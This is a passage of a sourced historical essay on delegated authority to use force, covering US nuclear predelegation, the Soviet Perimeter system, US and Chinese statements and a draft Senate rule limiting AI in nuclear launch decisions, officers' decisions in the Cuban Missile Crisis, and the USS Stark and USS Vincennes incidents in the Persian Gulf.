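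The public documents end soon afterwards and do not show whether President Richard Nixon changed the Furtherance instructions. In 1977 Ellsberg said he had heard that Nixon renewed the authority with modifications. Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least until the late 1980s, and Ellsberg has said that every Cold War president through Ronald Reagan delegated the authority. Whether any predelegation remains in force is secret. Plans to keep a lawful successor alive and in contact may have replaced it, because they address the same fear of a strike on the leadership.

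### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had the same fear, especially once they believed that American missiles could reach Moscow within about ten minutes. They responded with Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. It gave the decision to launch to a small crew that could act only after a largely automatic procedure had found that certain conditions were met.

The fullest public accounts are David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) and an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired* the same year. They describe a system that senior leaders had to switch on in a crisis. It then used seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If they did not, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch command rockets.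 These carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they flew across the country. The Soviet military tested this last step in November 1984, when a command rocket transmitted an order and a ballistic missile lifted off in response.

On this account, Perimeter required more evidence than the surviving text of the American Atlantic instructions did, because losing contact with superiors was not enough on its own. The officers in the bunker were also much more junior than an American theatre commander and would have known less about the war.

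What those officers really decided is disputed. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but the leadership rejected it, leaving the crew as a human barrier, whereas popular accounts often describe a computer that launches by itself. The crew may be a weak barrier, since the military trained them to carry out a procedure, and by the time they had a choice the system would have indicated that their country was under nuclear attack and their leaders were probably dead. Both accounts rely heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Its present form, and how much of it is automatic, are unknown.

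Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to give the centre more time. He argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could switch it on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. This is a serious argument for delegation, but it depends on the sensors not mistaking one accidental explosion for an attack, and on the leader trusting the system enough to wait. If Perimeter was also meant to deter Washington, keeping it secret made as little sense as keeping Eisenhower's instructions secret. Wargame experiments have since tested how people respond to automated retaliation.

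### Limits on machines in the launch decision

American law has so far placed only fairly weak limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing such a decision. A statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, and a later administration can rewrite the review.

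On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so jointly. They did not define human control or agree on a way to verify it, and Russia, which has the Perimeter system, was not a party to the statement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and the ban was still a recommendation to the Senate when the article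 appeared that summer. It would become law only if both chambers kept it in the final bill and the president signed it.

The committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. The committee's text would therefore allow a machine to help choose targets, as long as a person decided to launch. A machine might also supply the warning on which that person acts, and someone with only a few minutes to respond may have little basis for rejecting it. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, could arguably comply too, since its officers make the final choice. Eisenhower's instructions would clearly comply, because the text requires a human to decide but does not require that human to be the president.

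## Local decisions in the Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis began in mid-October 1962, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October. The day before, Soviet officers out of contact with their superiors twice had to decide whether to use force. Two generals in Cuba had a U-2 shot down against orders, and a submarine captain may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

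### The shot at the U-2

Soviet forces in Cuba had little freedom to open fire. In September 1962 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the General Staff, Matvei Zakharov, reserved for the Soviet government the decision to send those forces into combat (Malinovsky and Zakharov, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*, 1962). Moscow did delegate some narrow powers of self-defence. According to Zakharov and Ivanov (1962), the captain of the *Indigirka*, which carried nuclear warheads to Cuba, could decide on his own to fire his anti-aircraft guns if somebody was obviously trying to seize or sink the ship, provided he told Moscow at the same time.

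The historian Serhii Plokhy, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reconstructed what happened next, largely from the recollections of Soviet officers. On the evening of 26 October, General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, expected an American attack within hours. He cabled Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck Soviet positions, and Khrushchev and Malinovsky approved. No attack came, and at about eight the next morning, with the weather worsening, Pliev told his units to fire only if attacked directly and not to shoot at any American plane without his personal order.

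An hour later Soviet radar picked up a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson, who spent more than an hour over the island photographing missile sites. Regimental commanders pressed for permission to shoot, and the duty officer of their air defence division passed the request to Pliev's headquarters. Pliev, who had kidney disease and had been up all night, had gone to rest, and his deputies could not reach him. General Stepan Grechko, the deputy in charge of air defence, told another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, that Washington would have the photographs in a few hours. When the radar operator warned that the plane would be back over the American base at Guantanamo in five minutes, Grechko decided to fire. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he told Garbuz, who agreed. The U-2 then vanished from the radar screens, but nobody withdrew the order. When it reappeared, a missile battery near Banes,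 in eastern Cuba, shot it down and killed Anderson.

The men at the launchers, their regimental commanders and the division all waited for permission, as Pliev's order required. The rule held until the request reached two generals who knew about the ban but whose orders the division would obey. The generals had identified the plane correctly and understood what it was doing, so firing on it was an unauthorised action rather than a mistaken engagement. Pliev's order did not allow Grechko to fire without an answer, but he behaved as though he were under command by negation, in which a subordinate may act unless a superior forbids it.

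He wanted to keep the photographs out of American hands. Malinovsky (1962) told Khrushchev the next morning that the regiment had fired for this reason. Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), a blog history of the incident, adds that Anderson had flown over a battery of Soviet cruise missiles near Guantanamo, which would have been a more valuable discovery than another picture of a known site. But Pliev's staff had concluded the evening before that the Americans had already found many of the ballistic missiles, so much of the secret was already out.

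Asking Moscow first would very likely have helped. By holding fire, the Soviet side would have lost some secrecy but no lives. The generals also did not know that an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging, but Moscow did. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), sent on 28 October under the two men's code names, Malinovsky cited the emerging agreement when he told Pliev that he had been "too hasty".

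Malinovsky's word "hasty" was a mild reproach for a shot that could have started a war. Plokhy writes that the generals broke explicit orders from Moscow, but the ban he describes in most detail is Pliev's own, and "hasty" is an odd word for disobedience. Malinovsky may not have wanted to draw attention to his loss of control. In his report to Khrushchev, he named no officers and did not judge what they had done. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that Khrushchev was still alarmed and worried that a single spark could now cause an explosion.

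Moscow then tightened the rules. Later on 28 October Malinovsky ordered Pliev not to send up fighters, in case they collided with American reconnaissance planes, and referred to an existing order not to use the S-75, the type of missile that had hit Anderson. Pliev's rule of the previous morning had let crews fire back at an attacker, but the new orders, read literally, barred them from using their best weapon against high-flying aircraft even if American bombers arrived. Moscow had accepted a greater risk that crews would respond too late in order to rule out a second unauthorised shot.

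### The plan that Kennedy set aside

Nobody in Washington knew that the generals had acted on their own, and a government that sees only the result of a local decision will naturally assume it is policy. When McNamara brought the news to the Executive Committee, Kennedy's group of advisers for the crisis, the president called it an escalation and asked how it fitted with the letters he had just received from Khrushchev. McNamara replied that he did not know how to interpret it.

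According to its record for 23 October, the committee had already planned for the loss of a U-2. If hostile action brought one down, the committee expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely to be responsible. Retaliation was not automatic, because Kennedy kept the final decision for himself and delegated it to McNamara in case Kennedy could not be reached.

On October 27 Kennedy postponed retaliation by roughly a day. Bundy noted in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that the choice of response would wait until they knew whether the next day's reconnaissance flights met opposition and how Khrushchev and U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, had replied. Meanwhile, planning continued for an attack on any missile site that fired on American planes. At nine that evening, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the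 Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Kennedy said that if the planes came under fire the next day, and he knew the results of U Thant's talks, the United States should destroy the anti-aircraft missile sites from the air. He also approved the call-up of 24 air reserve squadrons, which an invasion would need. Khrushchev accepted a settlement during the delay.

The delay did little harm because retaliation, unlike self-defence, could wait. Anderson was already dead, and the battery near Banes threatened other pilots only if Washington sent them within range. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, the Joint Chiefs agreed that no U-2s should fly the next day and planned instead to photograph Cuba from a transport plane that would stay out of the missiles' range.

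The plan of 23 October suited a situation in which the loss of a U-2 meant that Moscow had chosen to fight. By 27 October Khrushchev was bargaining, and the evidence about his intentions was mixed. Whoever writes a rule in advance has to guess which facts will matter, and this rule made no exception for a shot that Moscow had not ordered. That afternoon, no one on the American side could have established that Moscow had not ordered the shot. To decide to wait, they only had to recognize that they did not understand what had happened.

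The plan was defensible because it spared a president from improvising and promised pilots that somebody would protect them. If Moscow really had begun a campaign to stop American reconnaissance, a day's hesitation could have encouraged more shots, and the Air Force would have lost sight of the missiles just when it might have had to bomb them. But the plan was secret, so it could not deter anyone. Moscow heard the threat only after the U-2 had been shot down. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962), the president's brother Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that night that the military was demanding permission to return fire and that the government would have to do so. The president thus gained some bargaining value from retaliation he had not carried out. Robert Kennedy also conveyed a secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey.

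An American strike on the battery would have met the condition in Pliev's cable of the 26th, under which Soviet crews were to use every anti-aircraft weapon they had if American aircraft attacked their positions. More American losses would then have strengthened the case for the wider air attack already in preparation. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), Khrushchev opened the Soviet leadership's meeting on 28 October by saying that an order had gone out to strike back in case of attack. The notes do not specify the target or the weapons. Each side had a defensible rule for responding to the other's first attack, and together the two rules could have led to several rounds of strikes before either leader made a new decision.

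Kennedy's restraint might not have lasted another day. Cuban gunners, whom Moscow did not command, had also begun shooting. A chronology on rvsn.ruzhany.info, a website about the Soviet missile forces, records that Fidel Castro had ordered them to fire on all American aircraft over the island, reportedly replacing an order to fire only on groups of two or more flying low. The Soviet ambassador asked him to cancel the order but apparently failed to persuade him. Several American planes reported ground fire on the 27th. If that had continued on the 28th, Kennedy's new condition for attacking the missile sites would nearly have been met, although the gunners were not Soviet and the missile crews had orders to hold fire.

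### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left their base in the far north on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. When the crisis began, the leadership in Moscow recalled many of the surface ships bound for Cuba but let the submarines continue, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and repeated equipment failures on board the submarines.

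The US Navy wanted the submarines to surface so that it could identify them. It dropped practice depth charges as a signal to come up, and Washington issued a notice explaining the procedure. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this method beforehand. The charges were about as powerful as hand grenades, but Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on the submarine B-59, remembered the explosions as sledgehammer blows on a metal barrel. There is no sign that the notice had reached the crew.

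On 27 October, American destroyers and aircraft kept contact with the Soviet submarine B-59 until its batteries ran down and it had to surface. American logs from 1962 record this. Accounts of what happened between the officers on board come almost entirely from memory, and they differ on where events took place and in what order.

Orlov's version appears in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), a book by a Russian journalist. In this version, the submarine is still underwater when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, orders the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouts, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then controls his anger, consults Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decides to surface.

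In a 2012 interview, Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the incident happened after B-59 had surfaced (National Security Archive, 2022). By his account, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night, met searchlights and gunfire from low-flying aircraft, and concluded that the war had started. He ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

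Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997, after Savitsky had died. He described aircraft 20 to 30 metres above the tower and more than 300 shells fired past the boat. He said, as a hypothetical, that a commander in that position could instinctively have ordered a dive, and that once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or beside it. He did not claim to have helped prevent anything, and he mentioned nuclear weapons only when he referred to a newspaper headline.

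| Claim about B-59 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American ships signalled with practice depth charges and the submarine surfaced on the evening of 27 October | US Navy deck logs and reports from 1962 |
| American forces behaved aggressively towards it | The Soviet commanders' report of December 1962; Arkhipov in 1997 |
| Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo | Orlov, Ketov and two other officers of B-59, all speaking decades later |
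| Arkhipov talked him out of it | Ketov; in Orlov's version Arkhipov was one of two officers consulted |

The report that the submarine commanders prepared in December 1962 did not mention the incident. That counts only somewhat against the story, because officers who had nearly started a nuclear war would have had good reason to leave it out of a briefing for their leaders. Arkhipov had a similar motive in 1997, when he complained that the press was defaming the Soviet navy. Ketov was not on board and presumably heard the story from someone who was. Orlov was on board, but he could have witnessed the exchange only if it took place below deck, as he said.

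It seems fairly likely that Savitsky gave or began to give such an order, because several men from the crew said so and the navy had nothing to gain from the story. How close he came to a launch is much less certain. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly* gives more credit to luck and good manners. According to its reviewer in The American Scholar, the book credits two men with preventing the disaster, a clumsy submariner and the captain of the American destroyer *Cony*, who apologised for the incident.

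Savitsky's authority is also unclear. Material from a 2002 conference in Havana, reposted by Daily Kos (2003), describes orders that allowed him to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull. No one has claimed that the hull was holed, so under those orders a launch would have exceeded his authority, even if he believed he was at war. A requirement to ask Moscow could not have helped him decide, because he had no contact with Moscow. It could have stopped him only if a coded lock on the torpedo had enforced it, and none of these accounts mentions such a lock.

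### Nuclear weapons ashore

Pliev had far more nuclear weapons than the submarines did. National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads in Cuba: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of about 110 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. The units with these tactical weapons could physically use them, whereas crews apparently needed codes from Moscow to launch the ballistic missiles that could reach American cities.

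It is still disputed whether Soviet commanders in Cuba ever had permission to use tactical nuclear weapons. A draft order of 8 September 1962, closely resembling American predelegation at the time, would have let Pliev decide to use them against an American attack if he could not contact Moscow. Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of the deployment, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same instructions orally before they left for Cuba, and other veterans agreed. The draft shows that somebody in the ministry wanted the arrangement, but the missing signature suggests that Khrushchev had not approved it. Memories of a conversation thirty years earlier are weak evidence that Malinovsky gave permission anyway.

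Soviet leaders discussed the subject again on the night of 22 October, shortly before Kennedy announced that he had found the missiles. The surviving notes are terse, but Khrushchev seems at first to have thought that no one should use nuclear weapons initially, but that the forces could use the tactical ones against an airborne landing. Malinovsky urged his colleagues to wait, apparently because a hasty order might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. At 23:30 he ordered Pliev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the ballistic missiles and the entire stock of nuclear warheads.

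On 27 October Malinovsky went further and "categorically" confirmed that Pliev could not use nuclear weapons of any kind without orders from Moscow. He named the cruise missiles, the Lunas and the aircraft. The National Security Archive reads this as indirect support for Gribkov, since Malinovsky would have had little reason to forbid their use so firmly unless the commanders thought they might use them. But Malinovsky wrote that he was confirming a prohibition, so it could just as well have been in force all along. Whatever Pliev had believed in September, his written instructions were clear by that afternoon, and they made no exception for lost communications.

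The Archive nevertheless concludes that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons at once against an American landing. The cables suggest that this is too confident, but the U-2 shootdown gives some reason to take it seriously. Malinovsky's cable is timed 16:30. At 18:20 Moscow time, less than two hours later if both times are on the same clock, Pliev's deputies broke a different ban because they could not find him to lift it. A nuclear strike would have required more steps, including the release of warheads from storage, and the officers involved would have felt the difference. Still, if bombs had been falling and the link to Moscow had been dead, the main restraint on them would have been a sentence in a telegram. American planners did not know about this risk. They had photographed the Luna launchers but discounted the possibility of nuclear warheads for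 them, and they mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for a conventional coastal defence weapon.

Moscow settled the question of authority by removing the weapons. In November, Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, Anastas Mikoyan, at first proposed training Cuban forces and gradually handing the remaining arms over to them. Then Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that the Soviet Union could not control Castro, and the last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

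### The second officer

On 27 October, officers' discretion led to one shot that neither government wanted and, if Orlov or Ketov is roughly right, prevented a far worse one. Savitsky, who did not fire, was more cut off from headquarters than Grechko and under much greater strain, so distance from headquarters does not explain the difference. Each man also had a senior colleague beside him. A rule that two officers must agree would not have stopped the shot at the U-2, because Garbuz agreed with Grechko. Garbuz was looking at the same aircraft, after the same bad night, with the same worry about the photographs, so his consent added almost nothing to Grechko's judgement. Arkhipov was aboard Savitsky's boat by chance. In Ketov's telling, he could see from the tower what Savitsky had misread, and as the brigade's chief of staff he had the standing to call a captain back.

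## USS Stark and USS Vincennes in the Persian Gulf, 1987 and 1988

The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes. On 17 May 1987 the crew of the frigate *Stark* tracked an approaching Iraqi fighter but did not fire before it hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 of the crew. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59, both crews could talk to their headquarters by radio, and both did so in the last minutes of each encounter.

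Iran and Iraq were at war, and since 1984 both had been attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. American warships patrolled the same waters, and airline routes covered at least half of the area.

### The attack on Stark

Captain Glenn Brindel of *Stark* could defend his ship without asking permission. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, described the rules then in force in a report that the US Navy (2018) supplied as a heavily censored copy. A commander had "not only the right, but also the responsibility" to protect his unit, and nothing in the rules was to stop him from defending it against an imminent threat of attack. The orders included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A commander was to ask unidentified aircraft to identify themselves, warn them if they did not answer, and then take further steps to get their attention.

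In February, staff officers had also warned the Stark's crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Brindel attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack flights the day before his ship was attacked.

At about 8 p.m. local time, an American radar plane warned *Stark* of an approaching Iraqi Mirage F-1, according to the US Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Another American ship, *Coontz*, kept reporting the fighter's position by radio. At 8.15 Brindel visited the combat information centre, the room where officers follow contacts and control the weapons, and told the tactical action officer, the lieutenant in charge there, to keep a close eye on the aircraft. At 8.55 he asked from the bridge why *Stark*'s radar did not show it. Two minutes later he went to his cabin.

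By 9.01 a radar operator was tracking the Mirage continuously. At 9.03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, he asked to radio the standard warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait". At 9.05 the Mirage turned towards the ship from about 32 miles away, and nobody in the room noticed. The ship was within the 38-mile nominal range of the aircraft's Exocet missiles. The pilot fired the first at 9.07. At about the same time, the tactical action officer saw the turn on radar and told his staff to call the captain and warn the aircraft. The first warning went out at 9.08, as the pilot was firing the second missile. Both missiles hit at about 9.09. The first did not explode, but it did more damage than the second because its burning fuel spread further inside the ship.

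*Stark* had anti-aircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun, machine guns, decoy launchers and an automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles. The automatic gun stayed on standby throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 8.50 and had not come back. The weapons control officer's post was unmanned. When an ensign went to fill it, he found the ship's second-in-command, who had come in to discuss paperwork, sitting in the chair. A sailor armed the decoy launchers seconds before the first hit. Nobody gave an order to fire, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

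These lapses happened because the tactical action officer had little or no belief that the Iraqi pilot might attack, and the watch had been organising to collect data for the report it would have to file after the aircraft flew past.

Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended it "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. His investigators accused Brindel of laxness and recommended courts-martial for him and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. The admiral who reviewed the case reprimanded them instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*. Both men left the Navy.

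In a letter covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel conceded that the watch had been deficient but blamed the ship's radars and electronics. The automatic tracking system was indeed out of order, and the anti-missile gun had a wiring fault. But an operator had been tracking the Mirage by hand for about six minutes when the pilot fired, so faulty equipment cannot explain why nobody sent a warning or called the captain in that time.

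The Iraqi pilot attacked *Stark* by mistake, and the ship's crew acted late. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the pilot believed that his target was inside a zone Iran had declared closed to shipping, and was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. American investigators put *Stark* 10 to 15 miles outside the zone, while Iraq put it well inside.

### The rules after Stark

Sharp recorded that the rules of engagement changed after the attack but did not say how. The best public account is in Admiral William Crowe's endorsement of the *Vincennes* inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988). Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revised rules clarified commanders' "authority to take positive protective measures when hostile intent was manifested". Commanders learned that they did not have to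 wait to be shot at and that they had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people".

Brindel's rules had already contained both points, so "clarified" seems to be the right word, and the change was probably more in emphasis than in authority. Some doubt remains because censors removed nearly all of the 1988 rules from the published report and part of the 1987 rules from Sharp's. Whatever the wording, captains could see that the Navy had ended the career of an officer who held fire too long.

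In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice to airmen, telling aircraft over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. Under the notice, aircraft that did not answer, or that flew in a threatening manner, might be at risk from American defensive measures. An airliner could now look more dangerous simply because its pilot was not listening and did not answer.

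### Seven minutes on Vincennes

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. The cruiser had reached the region in May 1988 and had never been in combat. Its captain, Will Rogers, had reason to expect trouble. During a battle between American and Iranian ships on 18 April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Iran had since moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

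On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:15 (all times are GMT), the crew of *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired at them. Rogers headed for the boats with the frigate *Montgomery*, and at 06:39 he asked for permission to open fire. Headquarters asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving, and he replied that they were approaching. Headquarters gave permission at 06:41, and both ships opened fire at 06:43.

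Four minutes later Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Its route led towards the gunfight. *Vincennes* detected it at 47 miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The man responsible for identification checked the airline timetable at his console but did not match the aircraft to a flight.

The serious identification error followed at about 06:50. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to radar with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship's computers recorded only a Mode III code from the airliner, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate device. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so the supervisor announced a possible F-14.

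Fogarty traced the false reading to the way the device worked. When the supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, the device began checking for replies from that distance. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. By then the device was still checking the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its reply to the ship. Somebody then tagged the contact as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain.

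Between 06:49 and 06:54 *Vincennes* sent several warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. Nobody answered. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with take-off and two sets of air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the civilian channel. If he had been, he would have heard messages to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, described by its course, speed and height or position. Some of the messages on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty recommended that ships include the transponder code in such warnings, so that a pilot could tell they were meant for him.

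At about 06:51 *Vincennes* told headquarters that it would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and headquarters agreed. An officer in the combat information centre noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, his air-warfare adviser wanted to shoot, but Rogers held fire because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter.

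Rogers was also fighting the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship had to turn sharply at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. He gave the order to fire at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat. Two missiles hit the Airbus about eight miles from the ship.

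### Climbing on the tapes, diving in the room

In the last half minute before the order, a petty officer kept reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. The ship's recordings show that it climbed the whole way. The table compares the recorded height with what crew members later said they had seen or heard.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | A crew member's recollection |
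|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

The sailors sending the radio warnings from the same room had read out the correct heights of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet as the aircraft approached.

Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, already convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack, had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. They called this "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the petty officer might have read out the shrinking distance, which listeners took for height, or confused the two numbers on his display. Some of the recollections may have formed afterwards. One supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit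 it.

The reports reached Rogers through his air-warfare adviser, who did not look at his own display, which would have shown the climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, noted that Rogers ran his team through command by negation and relied on operators to read the displays.

Aegis recorded the aircraft accurately, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the inquiry blamed the operators, which is only partly fair because the design made both errors easier. The identification device did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large screens Rogers was watching could not show height. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and he recommended changing the displays to show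 whether a contact was climbing or descending.

The way the system numbered aircraft may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474 and later as 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Several crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, but its actual speed was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, so the similarity in speeds may be a coincidence.

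### The inquiry and its critics

Fogarty found no negligence, recommended that nobody be punished and said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for passing on reports without checking them. Crowe objected, and the Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter. Rogers's behaviour favours Crist's view. At 20 miles he already believed he was facing a silent F-14 on a closing course, and he waited. Over the next ten miles, two things changed. People told him the aircraft was diving, and he began to run out of time. Nobody can separate the two influences, but the reports of a dive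 probably affected his decision.

Crowe also argued that Rogers would probably have fired even without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". He wrote that Rogers was entitled to link it to the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that "The proof never came." Air defenders apply the same burden of proof under weapons free. Crowe was defending the captain, but if he was right, any airliner leaving Bandar Abbas on that course during the fight was in danger unless its pilot answered the radio, however well the ship's crew read their displays.

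Fogarty nevertheless recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume a fixed-wing aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran was harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the proposal because international aviation channels were already handling the matter.

Critics have focused on how Rogers got into the fight. Commander David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine in 1989 that *Vincennes* had behaved aggressively for weeks beforehand. John Barry and Roger Charles argued in *Newsweek* in 1992 that the cruiser had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters. Crowe later acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters, although the ship had told aircraft in its radio warnings that it was in international waters. According to the encyclopaedia article *Iran Air Flight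 655*, the Iranian government has always maintained that the United States provoked its forces and then shot down the airliner recklessly.

This criticism concerns a less rushed decision, whether to fight the boats. Rogers had about 25 minutes between the shots at his helicopter and his request to fire on the boats, and officers above him approved that request. If he or they had chosen to keep clear of the boats, no surface battle would have been under way when the airliner flew over.

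### Did Stark cause Vincennes?

People often say that the captain of *Vincennes* fired too soon because the Navy had punished the captain of *Stark* for waiting. There is good evidence that *Stark* had some influence. Fogarty listed "the Stark incident" among the main grounds for Rogers's decision, and Crowe wrote that briefers stressed to every arriving ship its duty to defend itself in good time.

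The evidence that the attack on *Stark* was decisive is much weaker. Rogers gave the inquiry a list of 16 things he had considered, including the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the battle of 18 April, the holiday warnings and the reported dive. The list does not mention *Stark*, although censors blacked out one entry. The April battle could have made him expect aircraft to join a gunfight even if nobody had attacked *Stark*.

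Other crews worked under the same rules and with the same memory of the attack on *Stark*. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and Fogarty's report mentions no mistaken shot among them. On 2 July the crew of *Halsey* warned away a potentially threatening F-14 without firing. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 125 of the challenges and airliners for only two, which may have led crews to misjudge the odds. A crew could reasonably conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost never an airliner. It could equally have concluded that an approaching Iranian military aircraft was almost never attacking, although that conclusion was less reliable during a gunfight.

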